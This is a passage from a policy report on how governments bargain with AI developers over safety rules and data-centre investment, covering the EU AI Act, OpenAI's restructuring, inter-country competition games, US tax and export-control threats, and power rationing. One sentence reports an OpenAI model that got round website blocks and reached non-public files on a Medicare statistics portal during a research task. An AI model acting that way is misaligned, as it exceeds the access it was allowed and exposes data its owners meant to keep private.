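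The EU adopted the Act the following year with binding duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI signed the code of practice in 2025. The threat to leave did not keep these duties out of the law, but OpenAI may still have gained something. Altman had worried that a draft might class the company's models as high-risk, and the final Act instead gave general-purpose models separate duties. *Time* magazine later obtained documents showing that OpenAI had been lobbying officials on this point since 2022. If the company influenced the outcome, its private lobbying is a more likely cause than a remark that its chief executive withdrew within two days.

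### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's dispute with two American states in 2025 involved a different trigger. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and the charity still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end the charity's control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Investors had made a restructuring a condition of billions of dollars in funding.

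State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if charitable assets stop serving their purpose. Delaware's attorney general had this authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI had its headquarters and much of its property there. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI's executives, worried by the continuing opposition, had discussed leaving California. The company said it had no plans to do so. A move to Texas would mainly have punished California through lost jobs and tax revenue. Delaware would still have had authority over OpenAI as a Delaware corporation, and California could still have contested the removal of assets that OpenAI already held there for charitable purposes.

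On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead, on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. California also got OpenAI to commit to staying in the state.

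The power to stop a release is formally stronger than anything in SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. But its use depends on the people who hold it, and the foundation and the company shared nearly all their directors when the agreement took effect. Many charities and former employees had opposed the restructuring, so the attorneys general did not get everything their critics wanted.

Conditional investment worked in the states' favour here. OpenAI needed their consent before it could be sure of its investors' money, so delay hurt the company more than it hurt the states. Few governments can copy this, because most AI developers are ordinary companies with no charitable assets to supervise. But the case shows that a regulator can win safety commitments from a firm that is reportedly thinking of leaving, if the firm needs the regulator's consent and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

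### Whether EU rules spread to other markets

A firm that stays in the EU may apply the EU's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, distinguishes two forms of it, one in which companies adopt EU standards for all their customers and one in which other governments copy EU law. According to the theory, the effect occurs only if the EU has a large market and a capable regulator, firms cannot easily divert their business away from the EU, and supplying a separate version for the EU costs more than following its standards everywhere.

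EU privacy law is the best-known example of a regulation spreading beyond its jurisdiction. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and California and Brazil passed similar laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to spread in the same two ways, through companies' standards and other governments' laws. Crum describes them as particularly confident.

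The main dispute, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, is whether a developer can comply separately for the EU. Christoph argued in 2026 that AI is easier to divide by market than data processing was. To meet EU privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and handled data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, with full documentation for European customers and the minimum for everyone else. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap once the model is built. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that developers who sign the EU's code of practice will apply its safety measures worldwide, because the measures work on the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

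These positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, where reducing a risk may eventually mean changing the model. Whether a firm can limit compliance to one place depends largely on the duty. A developer can easily write a training-data summary for the EU alone. It can also report incidents only to the authorities that ask for them and switch some filters on or off by country. But if it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, it can't limit what it learns to one country. And protecting the model against theft in Europe is of little use if a thief can copy the same file from a server elsewhere. For the duties that matter most for catastrophic harm, Iradukunda seems mostly right.

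Suppose a developer earns 15 percent of its revenue in the EU, and a safeguard required there reduces what customers will pay by 10 percent. If the developer can confine the safeguard to the EU, it loses 1.5 percent of its revenue. If it has to build the safeguard into the one model it sells everywhere, it loses 10 percent. It would stay in the EU in both cases, but in the second it has far more reason to fight the rule. If the safeguard reduced prices by 16 percent, a developer with a single model would lose 16 percent of its revenue by complying and only 15 percent by leaving, so it would leave. A threat to withdraw is therefore most believable over the rules that would protect the most people outside the EU. Most testing and security duties probably cost far less than the safeguards in these examples, and they may even make customers more willing to buy.

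Governments have been slower than companies to follow the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru stands out for having passed two AI laws modelled on the EU's, while only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum notes that the US government has pushed back against the EU's digital rules, and Crum expects other countries to borrow selectively from the AI Act. A host country can still benefit from a safeguard a developer built for the EU, but it cannot enforce that safeguard. It loses the benefit if the EU drops the rule or the developer finds a way to limit the safeguard to the EU.

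### Small markets

Everything above assumes that the firm wants to keep selling in the country, but it may not care enough about a small one. Schwab and colleagues write that the countries in their study have to govern models from companies that they "cannot license or tax". They note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. But neither country is likely to bring an American developer much revenue yet.

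A firm can serve such a market late instead of leaving it altogether. Firms do this even in large markets. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but in the EU only in December, and Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about two months after most other countries. Both delays were due largely to EU rules on data and competition. A country with a fiftieth of the EU's sales could wait much longer, and its companies would meanwhile compete against foreign rivals with better models. One safety advantage of the delay is that the government can see how a model behaves elsewhere before its own citizens use it.

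People in the country may also still be able to use the model after the firm withdraws. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and people can reach many blocked services through a connection in another country. The government would then have lost the firm's cooperation but would still face some of the risk.

A threat to cancel a data centre is therefore more serious for a small country than for the EU. In Kenya, a developer could cancel the site and withhold its latest model, and lose very little by either. But if Kenya accepts the test results and documents the developer has already prepared for the EU, complying costs the developer almost nothing, and even a small market is worth keeping.

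## Rival host countries and the firms' home government

A government that resists one firm's threats may still worry that another country will drop the same safety requirement and get the data centre. President Trump played on this worry in August 2026 when he warned that a place which turns a data centre away will be "left behind" because "plenty of places" want it (Fox Business, *Trump says any governor or mayor should want to welcome an AI*).

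Host governments also have to deal with the firm's home government, which for most large AI firms is the US government. It can make a firm's threat more serious, stop the firm from keeping a promise, or impose safety conditions itself.

### A game between two hosts

Suppose two countries compete for one data centre, which is worth 10 to whichever country gets it. Each has a safety rule that is worth 4 to it wherever the firm builds. If both keep their rules, or both drop them, the firm is equally likely to choose either country. If only one drops its rule, the firm always builds there. The table shows the total value a country can expect in each case.

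| | The other country keeps its rule | The other country drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The country keeps its own rule** | 9 (half of 10, plus 4) | 4 (the rule alone) |
| **The country drops its own rule** | 10 (the data centre for certain) | 5 (half of 10) |

Each country does better by dropping its rule, getting 10 instead of 9 if the other keeps its rule and 5 instead of 4 if the other drops it. But if both drop their rules, they get 5 each instead of 9, because they have given up the rules and each still has only an even chance of getting the data centre. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

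Now suppose that dropping the rule alone raises a country's chance of getting the project only from 50 to 60 percent. That country can expect 6. The other has a 40 percent chance of the project, worth 4, and keeps a rule worth another 4, so it can expect 8. Neither country has a reason to drop its rule, because dropping it gives 6 instead of 9 if the other keeps its rule, and 5 instead of 8 if the other has dropped its rule.

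The host country is again tempted to relax its rule once doing so raises its chance of winning the project by more than 40 percentage points, because 40 percent of the project's value of 10 equals the rule's value of 4. In general, the threshold is the value of the rule divided by the value of the project.

With two equally attractive hosts, laxity would therefore have to raise a country's chance of getting the investment from 50 to more than 90 percent, so it would almost have to decide where the firm invests. With ten such hosts, a country is tempted to be lax if doing so raises its chance from 10 to more than 50 percent. The ten also have more to lose, because if the firm always picks the laxest country, they end up with 1 each instead of 5.

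Ministers may value the project and the rule differently from the country as a whole. Voters notice a new data centre but not an accident that a rule has prevented. A minister who values the rule at 1 will be tempted at 10 points.

Ministers also have to guess how much lax regulation matters to the firm. If both governments believe it decides where the firm invests, when it is really worth 10 points, both will drop their rules for no good reason. A firm negotiating with both has an interest in encouraging this mistake, and neither government can see what the firm is telling the other.

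### What decides where a data centre goes

If a country imposes a duty on everyone who sells AI models there, a firm should gain almost nothing by building its data centres in a laxer country, because it has to comply wherever it builds. It might still favour a lax country to encourage others to relax their rules. When a country drops a rule about data centres themselves, a firm that builds there saves money, and how much this matters depends on the size of the saving relative to everything else the firm looks for in a site.

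*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025 for the factors that attract six large American firms to a location. New AI sites cluster where renewable power is plentiful, the grid and fibre networks are mature, the climate makes cooling easy and policy is stable. The firms differ somewhat. Microsoft and Oracle tend to follow tax incentives and favourable regulation, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and fast connections to users.

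The study gives a reasonable list of what firms care about, but it can't show how much a safety rule matters, because it mixes several kinds of policy and most of its documents date from before August 2025, when the EU's first duties on general-purpose models took effect. Some of its projections also look high. It projects that by 2030 data centres in Ireland will need almost half as much power as the country can generate, well above the Irish regulator's projection for 2034. The two measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

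Firms can't always swap one country for another. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) quotes Ina Fried of Axios, who points out that companies often need data centres in several places. They want a backup if one site fails and short delays for users, and some laws require them to process data in a particular country. Other countries can't compete with a host for work that must be done within its borders.

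CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, estimated how firms would respond to a tax that raised the cost of American data centres by 15.6 percent. It concluded that they would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030 about 20 percent of the AI capacity they plan to build in the United States between 2026 and 2030, which amounts to about $450 billion of investment.

If capacity responded proportionally to costs, a safety rule that raised costs by 1 percent would stop, delay or move about 1.3 percent of capacity. At the costs that Kohli and colleagues give, 1 percent for a 1,000-megawatt site is $210 million to $310 million, which would pay for substantial security measures.

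CCIA has no obvious reason to understate the effect of a tax, so a cheap safety rule probably displaces little investment overall. But this is an average across a country's whole building programme, and many of those sites have no close rival. When a firm is choosing between two nearly identical sites, even a small cost could decide which one it picks.

Recent investment in Europe does not suggest that safety rules repel data centres. Google announced a €13 billion plan for Finland in September 2026, about a month after the EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act. The Express Tribune's *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (2026) calls the plan Google's largest investment in Europe so far. *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, attributed the choice to cybersecurity, clean energy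 and a growing AI industry.

Britain has no comparable AI law. In September 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave pledged a combined £31 billion there, mostly for AI infrastructure. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges.

Finland has cold weather and clean power, while British electricity is among the most expensive in Europe, so the Finnish project does not show that the AI Act attracts investment. Google also sells its models throughout the EU, so it would have the same duties under the Act if it built in Britain instead. The project is good evidence that a rule about sales need not drive a data centre away, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a costly rule for data centres themselves.

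Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims that investment "flows toward regulated markets, not away from them", because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is encouraging, but the effects of limiting factory emissions are only a rough guide to the effects of requiring tests of AI models.

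Abiri mainly discusses the race between the United States and China, in which each country weakens oversight for fear that the other will take the lead, and both end up less safe. This looks like the outcome of the game in which both countries drop their rules and get 5. But the game is a dilemma only if a country gains by weakening its rules. If Abiri is right about investment, a country that wants data centres loses nothing by keeping its rules and can ignore what its rivals do.

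None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI safety rules. A better test would compare sites with similar power prices and connection times on either side of a border, before and after one country adopted a security duty for data centres. On current evidence, a weaker safety rule probably raises a country's chance of winning the investment by a few percentage points in most contests, and by more where two sites are almost equal.

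### Agreeing on a shared minimum

Where countries do gain from lax rules, they can agree on a minimum standard. In the first version of the game, an agreement to keep both rules raises each country's expected gain from 5 to 9. Either could still get 10 by cheating, so each needs to be able to check on the other. Each can easily read the threshold and starting date in the other's law, but weak enforcement is much harder to detect, because a country can pass the agreed rule without hiring anyone to inspect data centres.

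A third country can undo the agreement by staying out of it. If the firm always picks the laxest of the three, each member gets only the 4 from its own rule. Either member could get 5 by leaving, dropping its rule and competing with the outsider on equal terms. The agreement is therefore least stable where firms care most about the rule, which is where its members need it most. It is more stable if the outsider lacks something the firm wants, such as spare electricity or nearby customers.

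On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

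Competition for data centres is a weak reason for Britain to let other countries act first. A bill on selling AI models in Britain would apply to developers wherever they built their data centres, so Britain would not need to wait for France. Waiting makes more sense for security rules that apply to data centres themselves. It might also make it harder for the US government to call a British law discriminatory, if that government had already endorsed the principles behind the law.

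The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could weaken or block any G20 principles. Principles don't bind a developer until a country turns them into law. Some countries that compete for data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, are not G20 members.

A narrower agreement, such as one between Britain and the EU, might do more. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, describes plans for the two to cooperate more closely on cybersecurity, AI and other matters. A data centre in Kent can serve many of the same customers as one in Belgium, so a common security standard would cover sites that compete with each other. Cooperation would have this effect only if it included common duties.

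An agreement between the United States and China would cover many of the leading developers. Trump said in November that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, but he gave no details (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump told a White House press conference that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He first said he would not allow them to build abroad, then said they could but would have to pay. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) notes that Trump did not specify how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it might start. *Trump says he plans to penalize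 companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also said he hadn't yet told his own officials about the plan.

Trump's one example was a company that wants to build in Finland. He did not name it, but Google's plan fits the description. The White House's summary of the briefing repeated his remarks, and Stan found no policy on the subject in any White House release that day.

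Trump had already complained about the Finnish project in September and blamed it on the difficulty of getting permits in the United States. He had a point, since local opposition had blocked many American projects and New York had paused permits for large data centres. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, replied that he was not very worried. *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (Suopanki, 2026) reports that he expected Google to stay because it had large contracts and commitments in Finland. Orpo also thought that Trump was really addressing an American audience. Both points are plausible, though a prime minister would be expected to express confidence in his country's biggest new investor.

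Trump probably could not impose such a tax alone. Bragg points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval. But his administration has found a way to collect money without a tax law. In August 2025 it let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD export certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calling the deal a "beta test" and suggesting that other industries might follow. The government could demand a similar payment before letting chips go to a foreign data centre, but only if the firm needed an export licence for them.

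Some members of Congress want to raise taxes on American data centres. In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to end the tax incentives for data centres and charge them a new excise tax, called a "Public Investment" tax (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) adds that American customers would pay a withholding tax when they used certain data centres. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, warns that congressional proposals like this could drive AI investment overseas. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a foreign government can't assume that American policy will keep pushing firms to build in the United States.

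A tax on foreign sites would make some firms' threats more believable. Take again the data centre that is worth £300 million more to a firm than its next-best project, and suppose that project is in Texas. The host country's rule about data centres would cost the firm £100 million. Without an American tax, a threat to cancel is a bluff, because the firm is still £200 million better off building in the host country. If the tax costs £250 million, the firm is £50 million better off in Texas and the threat is credible, but the host can still get the data centre by dropping the rule.

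If the tax costs more than £300 million, the firm will build in Texas even if the host drops the rule. The firm may have promised in good faith to build, before it knew about the tax. A host that has already dropped its rule will have done so without getting the investment.

Even the possibility of such a tax should make hosts less willing to compete on safety. In the two-country game, suppose Washington stops half of all foreign projects. Attracting the firm is then worth only 5, and each country does better by keeping its rule, even if the firm always picks the laxer country. A government can also ask the firm to carry some of this risk, for example by making the concession take effect only once construction starts.

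### Trade pressure over digital rules

A firm loses money if it cancels a profitable data centre to punish a government, but its home government can punish that government with tariffs at little or no cost to the firm. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat* that British business groups warn a dispute over a tax on large technology companies could cost manufacturers billions. This gives those manufacturers a reason to lobby their own government on the technology companies' behalf.

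In February 2025 the Trump administration warned that it would investigate taxes and regulations it considered discriminatory against American companies, and would respond with tariffs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*, Trump later also threatened to restrict semiconductor exports to countries that refused to drop their digital taxes. Export restrictions may be the worse threat for a government that wants data centres, which cannot run without chips.

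Britain has been under this pressure for most of Trump's second term. Its Digital Services Tax takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It also has an Online Safety Act that American officials dislike. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. It included aligning AI policy, developing standards together and promoting exports of data centres and AI models. The £31 billion of company pledges came with it.

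The deal soon fell through over British food standards, online safety rules and the digital tax. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood reports that the two sides still disagreed about the tax and online safety. The United States has since threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries with digital taxes. Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Britain indicated in August that it might reconsider its tax, after American officials said the threat was "not a bluff". Britain has not repealed the tax, and it seems to think that an international arrangement could eventually replace it.

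PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats told the Trump administration, days before Burnham became prime minister, that he would not target American technology firms. This resembles what Lindblom and Block described, except that the officials were anticipating a foreign government's reaction rather than investors'. The same concern may help explain why Burnham prefers international principles to a British AI bill, though he could have many other reasons.

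The EU has more weight in trade talks, but it has the same problem. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 440 to 151 for a trade deal with the United States that caps American tariffs on most European exports at 15 percent. Stan (2026) explains in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the United States has linked any further tariff relief to how the EU enforces its Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online content.

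These disputes are about taxes, online content and competition, so they don't show that Washington would impose tariffs over a duty to test AI models. The administration has criticised AI regulation, and in February 2025 the vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry". But American pressure didn't stop the EU from enforcing its duties on AI developers, which it began doing almost seven weeks after the vote on the trade deal.

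A tariff threat can still affect how a government treats data centres. Suppose a tariff costs a country 3 in the two-country game for as long as it keeps its safety rule. The rule is then worth only 1 to the country, and the turning point falls from 40 points to 10. If the tariff costs more than 4, the country will drop the rule even when no data centre is at stake. A firm's threat to build elsewhere may therefore succeed mainly because of the tariff, even if the firm never mentions it.

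The American government does not always want what the companies want. It promoted exports of data centres in the deal with Britain, and fourteen months later Trump threatened to tax the companies that built them. A host that weakens a rule to please Washington may therefore still fail to secure the investment.

### American control over models and data centres abroad

The home government can also impose safety conditions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Mythos 5. The order barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, a commentary from that month, explains that the company switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones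 quickly enough.

Officials said someone had got round the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models had it too. One of the warnings behind the order came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, which also hosts its models. The White House also said the model had reached an organisation tied to the Chinese government, but a source close to Anthropic disputed this. The models returned on 1 July.

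The order took effect within hours and needed no new law. A Canadian or European regulator could at most have removed the models from its own market, and would probably have taken much longer. If the danger was real, people in other countries benefited too. But American officials decided what counted as dangerous, and they singled out foreigners. Other governments could not have appealed, and they would have no say if Washington restored a model that their own experts considered unsafe.

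The commentary warns Canadian provinces seeking American data centres that the country that controls the model can override the host. It quotes Graeme Harrison, a Calgary investor, who expected the order to put "a chill" on the largest training sites outside the United States because investors would not pay for a model that Washington could ban. Harrison also runs data centres for finished models, so he has an interest in this view. The order had switched off Fable 5 in the United States too, so building there would have given no protection in June. But a later order might well spare American users, which would make a site abroad riskier.

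Nate Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, described American cloud companies as "just the domino to get the trend going". He wanted the province to eventually have computing that Canadians own and run, which would be slow and expensive to achieve. Canada's AI strategy commits more than C$3.5 billion, while the four largest American firms planned to spend US$725 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

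The US government's influence over foreign data centres depends on who runs them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment, while projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 27 percent, which accounted for 56 percent of the investment.

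The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. Without that portion, the American share rises from 48 percent to about three-quarters, though this may be too high because well-known companies are easier to identify. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024 and cover only $360 billion, less than half of the capital spending that five American firms planned for 2026. The researchers began by searching for "sovereign compute" projects in each country, which may have missed some ordinary commercial ones. The 48 percent is therefore a rough estimate, but it is safe to say that American firms run a large part of the world's foreign data centres.

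International law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. An American-operated data centre in Chile is therefore subject to both governments. The American Cloud Act already lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues note that when the two governments disagree, the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

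An earlier proposal would use data centre operators to regulate AI developers. An operator could keep records of large training runs, check that developers keep their commitments about compute, and cut off those that break the rules. If the United States required this of American operators everywhere, a host country could do little to attract them by having laxer rules than its neighbours. The US government could then do much of what a shared minimum standard is supposed to do, without persuading a dozen host countries to agree.

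Trump's administration has shown more interest in where data centres are than in what rules apply to them, so hosts should not count on an American rule soon. Such a rule would also not cover data centres run by Chinese or local operators, and firms might turn to those operators to avoid it. Hosts would still need their own rules for those data centres.

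## Bargaining positions that keep safety requirements and still attract data centres

A government that wants both a data centre and a safety requirement has to decide which parts of the requirement it would keep even if that meant losing the data centre. Otherwise it may give up every provision that could stop a dangerous model and present what remains of the law to voters as proof that it stood firm.

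### When a safety requirement is meaningful

A safety requirement is meaningful if it binds the developer, an authority enforces it, and a bad test result can keep a model off the country's market. It has to bind the developer because nobody else can retrain the model. Enforcement requires both penalties and staff who understand AI. A government that gives up any of these three conditions in a negotiation no longer has a meaningful safety requirement, even if the rule remains law.

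The EU AI Act meets all three conditions for the riskiest models, since the Commission can fine the developer and have the model withdrawn. But the Act does not require approval before release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for some time before anyone acted. California's SB 53 also binds developers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let the state stop a release.

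This definition is strict. SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections are useful, and a state that can get nothing better should keep them. But a government that starts with the power to block releases and ends up with only a duty on firms to publish documents has given up the most important part of its safety regulation.

Most countries would already fail the test. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have provisions in at least three of four areas of regulation. Eleven have provisions in all four, though only five of those have more than one provision in each. Yet almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

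### Leicht's objection

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks that countries without a frontier AI developer should govern deployment, meaning how organisations use AI models, and that using domestic law to constrain development is counterproductive. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. In his view, rules that reached foreign technology companies used to work partly because few people paid attention to them, and now many do.

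Some of the study's findings support him. There are few binding duties on developers outside the EU, and the jurisdictions' prohibitions cover how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do.

Schwab and colleagues argue that duties on users can't simply replace duties on developers. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning. A ban on making such images lets the police prosecute someone afterwards, but the developer could have prevented the harm. They also argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. They accept that none of these countries can write a treaty that constrains frontier developers, but think the countries can build the institutions that would make one work.

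The study counts legal provisions and doesn't measure whether developers behave differently where the law binds them, so it can't refute Leicht's claim that such laws achieve little. His point about delay looks weaker now that the EU has begun enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, but the one about political fragility is still reasonable, given American pressure on other EU digital rules.

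Much of the disagreement comes from treating the development and sale of a model as one thing. Chile can't stop a company in San Francisco from training a model, but it can forbid the company to sell that model in Chile until an independent evaluator has tested it, which is enough for a meaningful requirement. Losing sales in Chile would hurt a company much less than losing sales in the EU, though, so Leicht is closer to right about small markets.

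### Settle the safety law before negotiating over the site

A government can pass its safety law before negotiating over data centres, then offer firms help with what decides where they build, such as grid access, planning speed and energy prices. Once parliament has voted, ministers can honestly tell a firm that they have no authority to bargain over the law. Schelling argued more generally that a negotiator who visibly can't concede has an advantage over one who can.

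Firms may also prefer this order. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, argues that firms routinely invest in heavily regulated places but fear "sudden rule changes". The fear is greater with data centres because the money is sunk once the firm has built. A firm that can't predict the rules may demand higher returns, commit for a shorter time or stay away. The chapter argues this in general terms and doesn't measure the effect on data centres, but the argument is consistent with Przeworski and Wallerstein's finding that expected taxes can deter investment that settled taxes do not.

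Suppose a data centre would earn a firm $100 million before the cost of a new security rule. The rule will cost either $20 million or $140 million, depending on how parliament votes, and both are equally likely. If the firm builds now, it expects to earn $20 million on average. If it waits and builds only if the rule costs $20 million, it has an even chance of earning $80 million, which is worth $40 million on average, so it waits. If parliament had already passed a rule costing $50 million, the firm would earn $50 million and could start at once.

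Australia began courting AI developers before it had settled its law on AI safety. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government wanted frontier training in the country as a "matter of urgency", and its cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), they would have to allow independent evaluation, keep security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

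The plan followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI model that was researching spending on medicines got round website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the government presented the duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. The government had not set a date for the bill or the size of the penalties, and none of the announced powers would clearly let the regulator block a release. Australia's case suggests that a government can court two developers and propose to regulate them at around the same time, but it is not yet known whether Australia will keep the duties while it negotiates.

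The Australian government may have made its safety requirements harder to protect by combining them with rules for data centres. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the new duties as part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, which also covers data centres' use of power and water. A minister who needs the industry's cooperation on power could offer it a weaker testing duty in the same bill. Passing the developers' duties first, in a separate bill, would make such a trade harder to hide.

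Settling the law first takes time, and a firm that needs electricity soon may sign with another country meanwhile. The concessions also cost money. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators, which few countries could afford to match. Cheap electricity for a data centre can raise everyone else's bills. Faster planning and grid decisions usually cost the public less, though residents may get less time to object.

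AI changes so fast that any law will need revision within a few years, and a firm could see each revision as the sudden change it feared. A government can reduce this problem by setting a notice period and reviewing the law every year, much as California does with its definitions. It can't promise notice in an emergency, but a firm can't avoid that risk by building in the United States, where the government gave Anthropic only hours' notice in June 2026.

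### Make firms compete for scarce power

A shortage of electricity can strengthen a country's bargaining position by making firms compete with each other. The government works out how much power it can spare, publishes criteria and invites applications. If one firm threatens to leave, the government gives its place to the next applicant.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 through a competition. Applicants had to show that their project would benefit the economy and use energy efficiently. In July 2023 the government chose four of more than 20 applicants and awarded them about 80 megawatts in total. The winners included Microsoft and a consortium that included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The total was less than a tenth of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site, so Singapore was rationing a small amount of capacity among firms that strongly wanted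 it.

Much of the investment that Singapore turned away went to Johor, just across the water in Malaysia. *AI's Political Impact* calls Johor the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia and reports a backlash among residents. Singapore can't inspect the data centres there, even though its companies can use them.

Ireland rations grid connections by rule instead of by competition. Its grid operator had accepted almost no new data centres around Dublin for several years. Marciniak explains that the regulator's current policy makes network operators consider whether a proposed site is in a congested part of the grid. A new data centre must also match its demand with generation or storage and develop additional renewable supply. A firm that can meet these terms knows what it has to do and doesn't need a minister's favour. But the terms are expensive, which gives an advantage to large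 companies that can finance a power station.

Official discretion can also lead to corruption and lobbying. *AI's Political Impact* describes how Indonesian officials rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks, at an estimated cost to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah (less than $10 million). A similar problem can arise without anyone breaking the law. Britain plans to reserve and reallocate grid connections for "strategic" data centres, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined "strategic". Until it does, a firm may gain more from lobbying ministers than from improving its project.

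Businesses are already well placed to do that. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that they made up 79.3 percent of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. The figure comes from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, and EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous blogger, advised on that report. Some imbalance is natural because businesses build the data centres, but it is a good reason to publish the criteria before anyone applies.

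The main limit of rationing is that it works only when several firms are competing to build. Singapore attracts them with its excellent cable connections and nearby customers. A country with one interested firm can publish any criteria it likes, but the firm will know that it is the only applicant.

### Attach conditions to hosting

Governments increasingly ask firms for something in return for permission to build data centres. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (March 2026) cover energy, water, jobs, the national interest and access to compute for local start-ups and researchers. Federal regulators prioritise the proposals that best meet them. In July the government said it would replace the expectations with mandatory standards. Large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they use, and in return the government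 would simplify approvals, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

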